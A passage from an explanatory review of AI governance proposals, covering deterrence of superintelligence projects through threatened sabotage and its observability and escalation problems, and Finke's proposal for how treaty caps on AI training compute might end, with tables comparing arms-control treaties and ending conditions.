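A bigger problem is that governments may not be able to tell how far a rival's AI work has advanced. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress because better algorithms can produce sudden gains, as when the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025. Work may also be spread over many sites, and progress may be too fast for spies to follow. A government could therefore miss a real bid for dominance or attack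 a harmless project.

Attacks on harmless projects could be common even if governments reasoned well. If a government thinks that domination by a rival would be ten times as bad as the conflict a successful strike would cause, it should strike whenever it sees more than a 10 per cent chance that a project is a bid for dominance. Just above that threshold, nearly nine in ten strikes would hit projects that were not bids for dominance.

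Hendrycks and Khoja answer that such dangers come from the race to ASI and would exist without their proposal. They expect recursion to take months or years to produce ASI, leaving time to respond, and they want transparency to reduce mistakes. But a government that fears sabotage has a strong reason to hide its projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) finds that mutual threats of sabotage can be stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it. Secrecy and better security would undermine both conditions. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain.

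A missile strike could start a war between nuclear powers, and Wildeford and Delaney note that a cyberattack might too. In 2018 the United States declared that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If American leaders expected that, they would not take China's threat of sabotage seriously.

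Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, also object that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop its project, since it loses the project either way. If it thinks sabotage has a 90 per cent chance of success, it still has a 10 per cent chance of finishing if it continues and none if it stops. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state would have to spend heavily on protection, and that the threat could still push it towards safer methods. This is reasonable, but a threat that only slows a race and makes it more expensive is a much weaker deterrent than their comparison with nuclear weapons suggests.

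In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja compared their idea to America's attacks on Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison has since become less convincing, because a second war followed within months and the attackers' governments are now asking Iran to let inspectors find out what is left of the programme. Iran also differs from China and the United States in having no nuclear weapons.

Two proposals from RAND researchers rely less on threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favours mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would make the American AI industry more resilient so that a rival had less to gain by attacking it. This is nearly the opposite of keeping data centres vulnerable. It might discourage an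 attack, but it would also make a treaty harder to enforce against the United States.

### When should limits on AI end?

Few proposals for limiting AI explain how the limits would end. Finke's July 2026 paper considers this for an agreement between China and the members of NATO that caps the computing power used to train a model. The limits would loosen in steps as the parties met agreed conditions. None of the earlier treaties Finke surveys has such conditions. They mostly set a term or tell a state how to leave:

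| Treaty | Term | Notice to withdraw | Has anyone left? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then made indefinite | 3 months | North Korea, though many members dispute it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States, in 2002 |
| START, 1991 | 15 years, renewable for 5 at a time | 6 months | No |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | No, but Russia suspended its participation |
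| Nuclear weapons ban, 2017 | Unlimited | 12 months, or longer for a state at war | No |

Finke thinks the closest model may be START, which cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces. It combined numerical limits and detailed verification with a fixed term and a withdrawal clause like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's.

The paper judges each way of relaxing or ending the limits by four criteria, which Finke ranks. The first is accuracy, which means that the limits loosen only once the danger has fallen. The second is how much sovereignty states keep. The third is verifiability, which means that everyone can tell whether the condition for loosening the limits has been met. The last is whether earlier treaties offer a successful precedent.

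| Limits loosen or end when... | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parties consent, with no condition set in advance | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed term runs out | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state withdraws over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
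| Safety research and society are ready | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A later body's conditions are met | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Readiness is the only condition that scores high on accuracy, but nobody yet knows how to define it. It could mean that testers fail to make a capable model produce harmful output, or that researchers can fully explain the model's outputs. A record without incidents is easier to check, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an incident. The safety of restricted AI is also weak evidence of what unrestricted AI would do.

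Finke therefore recommends setting limits now and leaving the conditions for later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to complete a frontier data centre. The withdrawal clause is mainly for use if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up, and Finke would omit it if no outside country could.

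The agreement is weakest if the parties disagree after five years. A government that wanted to resume development could reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to end, and its companies could prepare in advance, as Finke acknowledges. Scher and colleagues would keep their limits until certain conditions were met, such as a years-long record of success in alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). That protects better against a premature end but gives a government that changes its mind more reason to cheat. A compromise would renew the limits automatically unless most parties, including both the United States and China, voted to relax them, and would keep a narrow right to withdraw.
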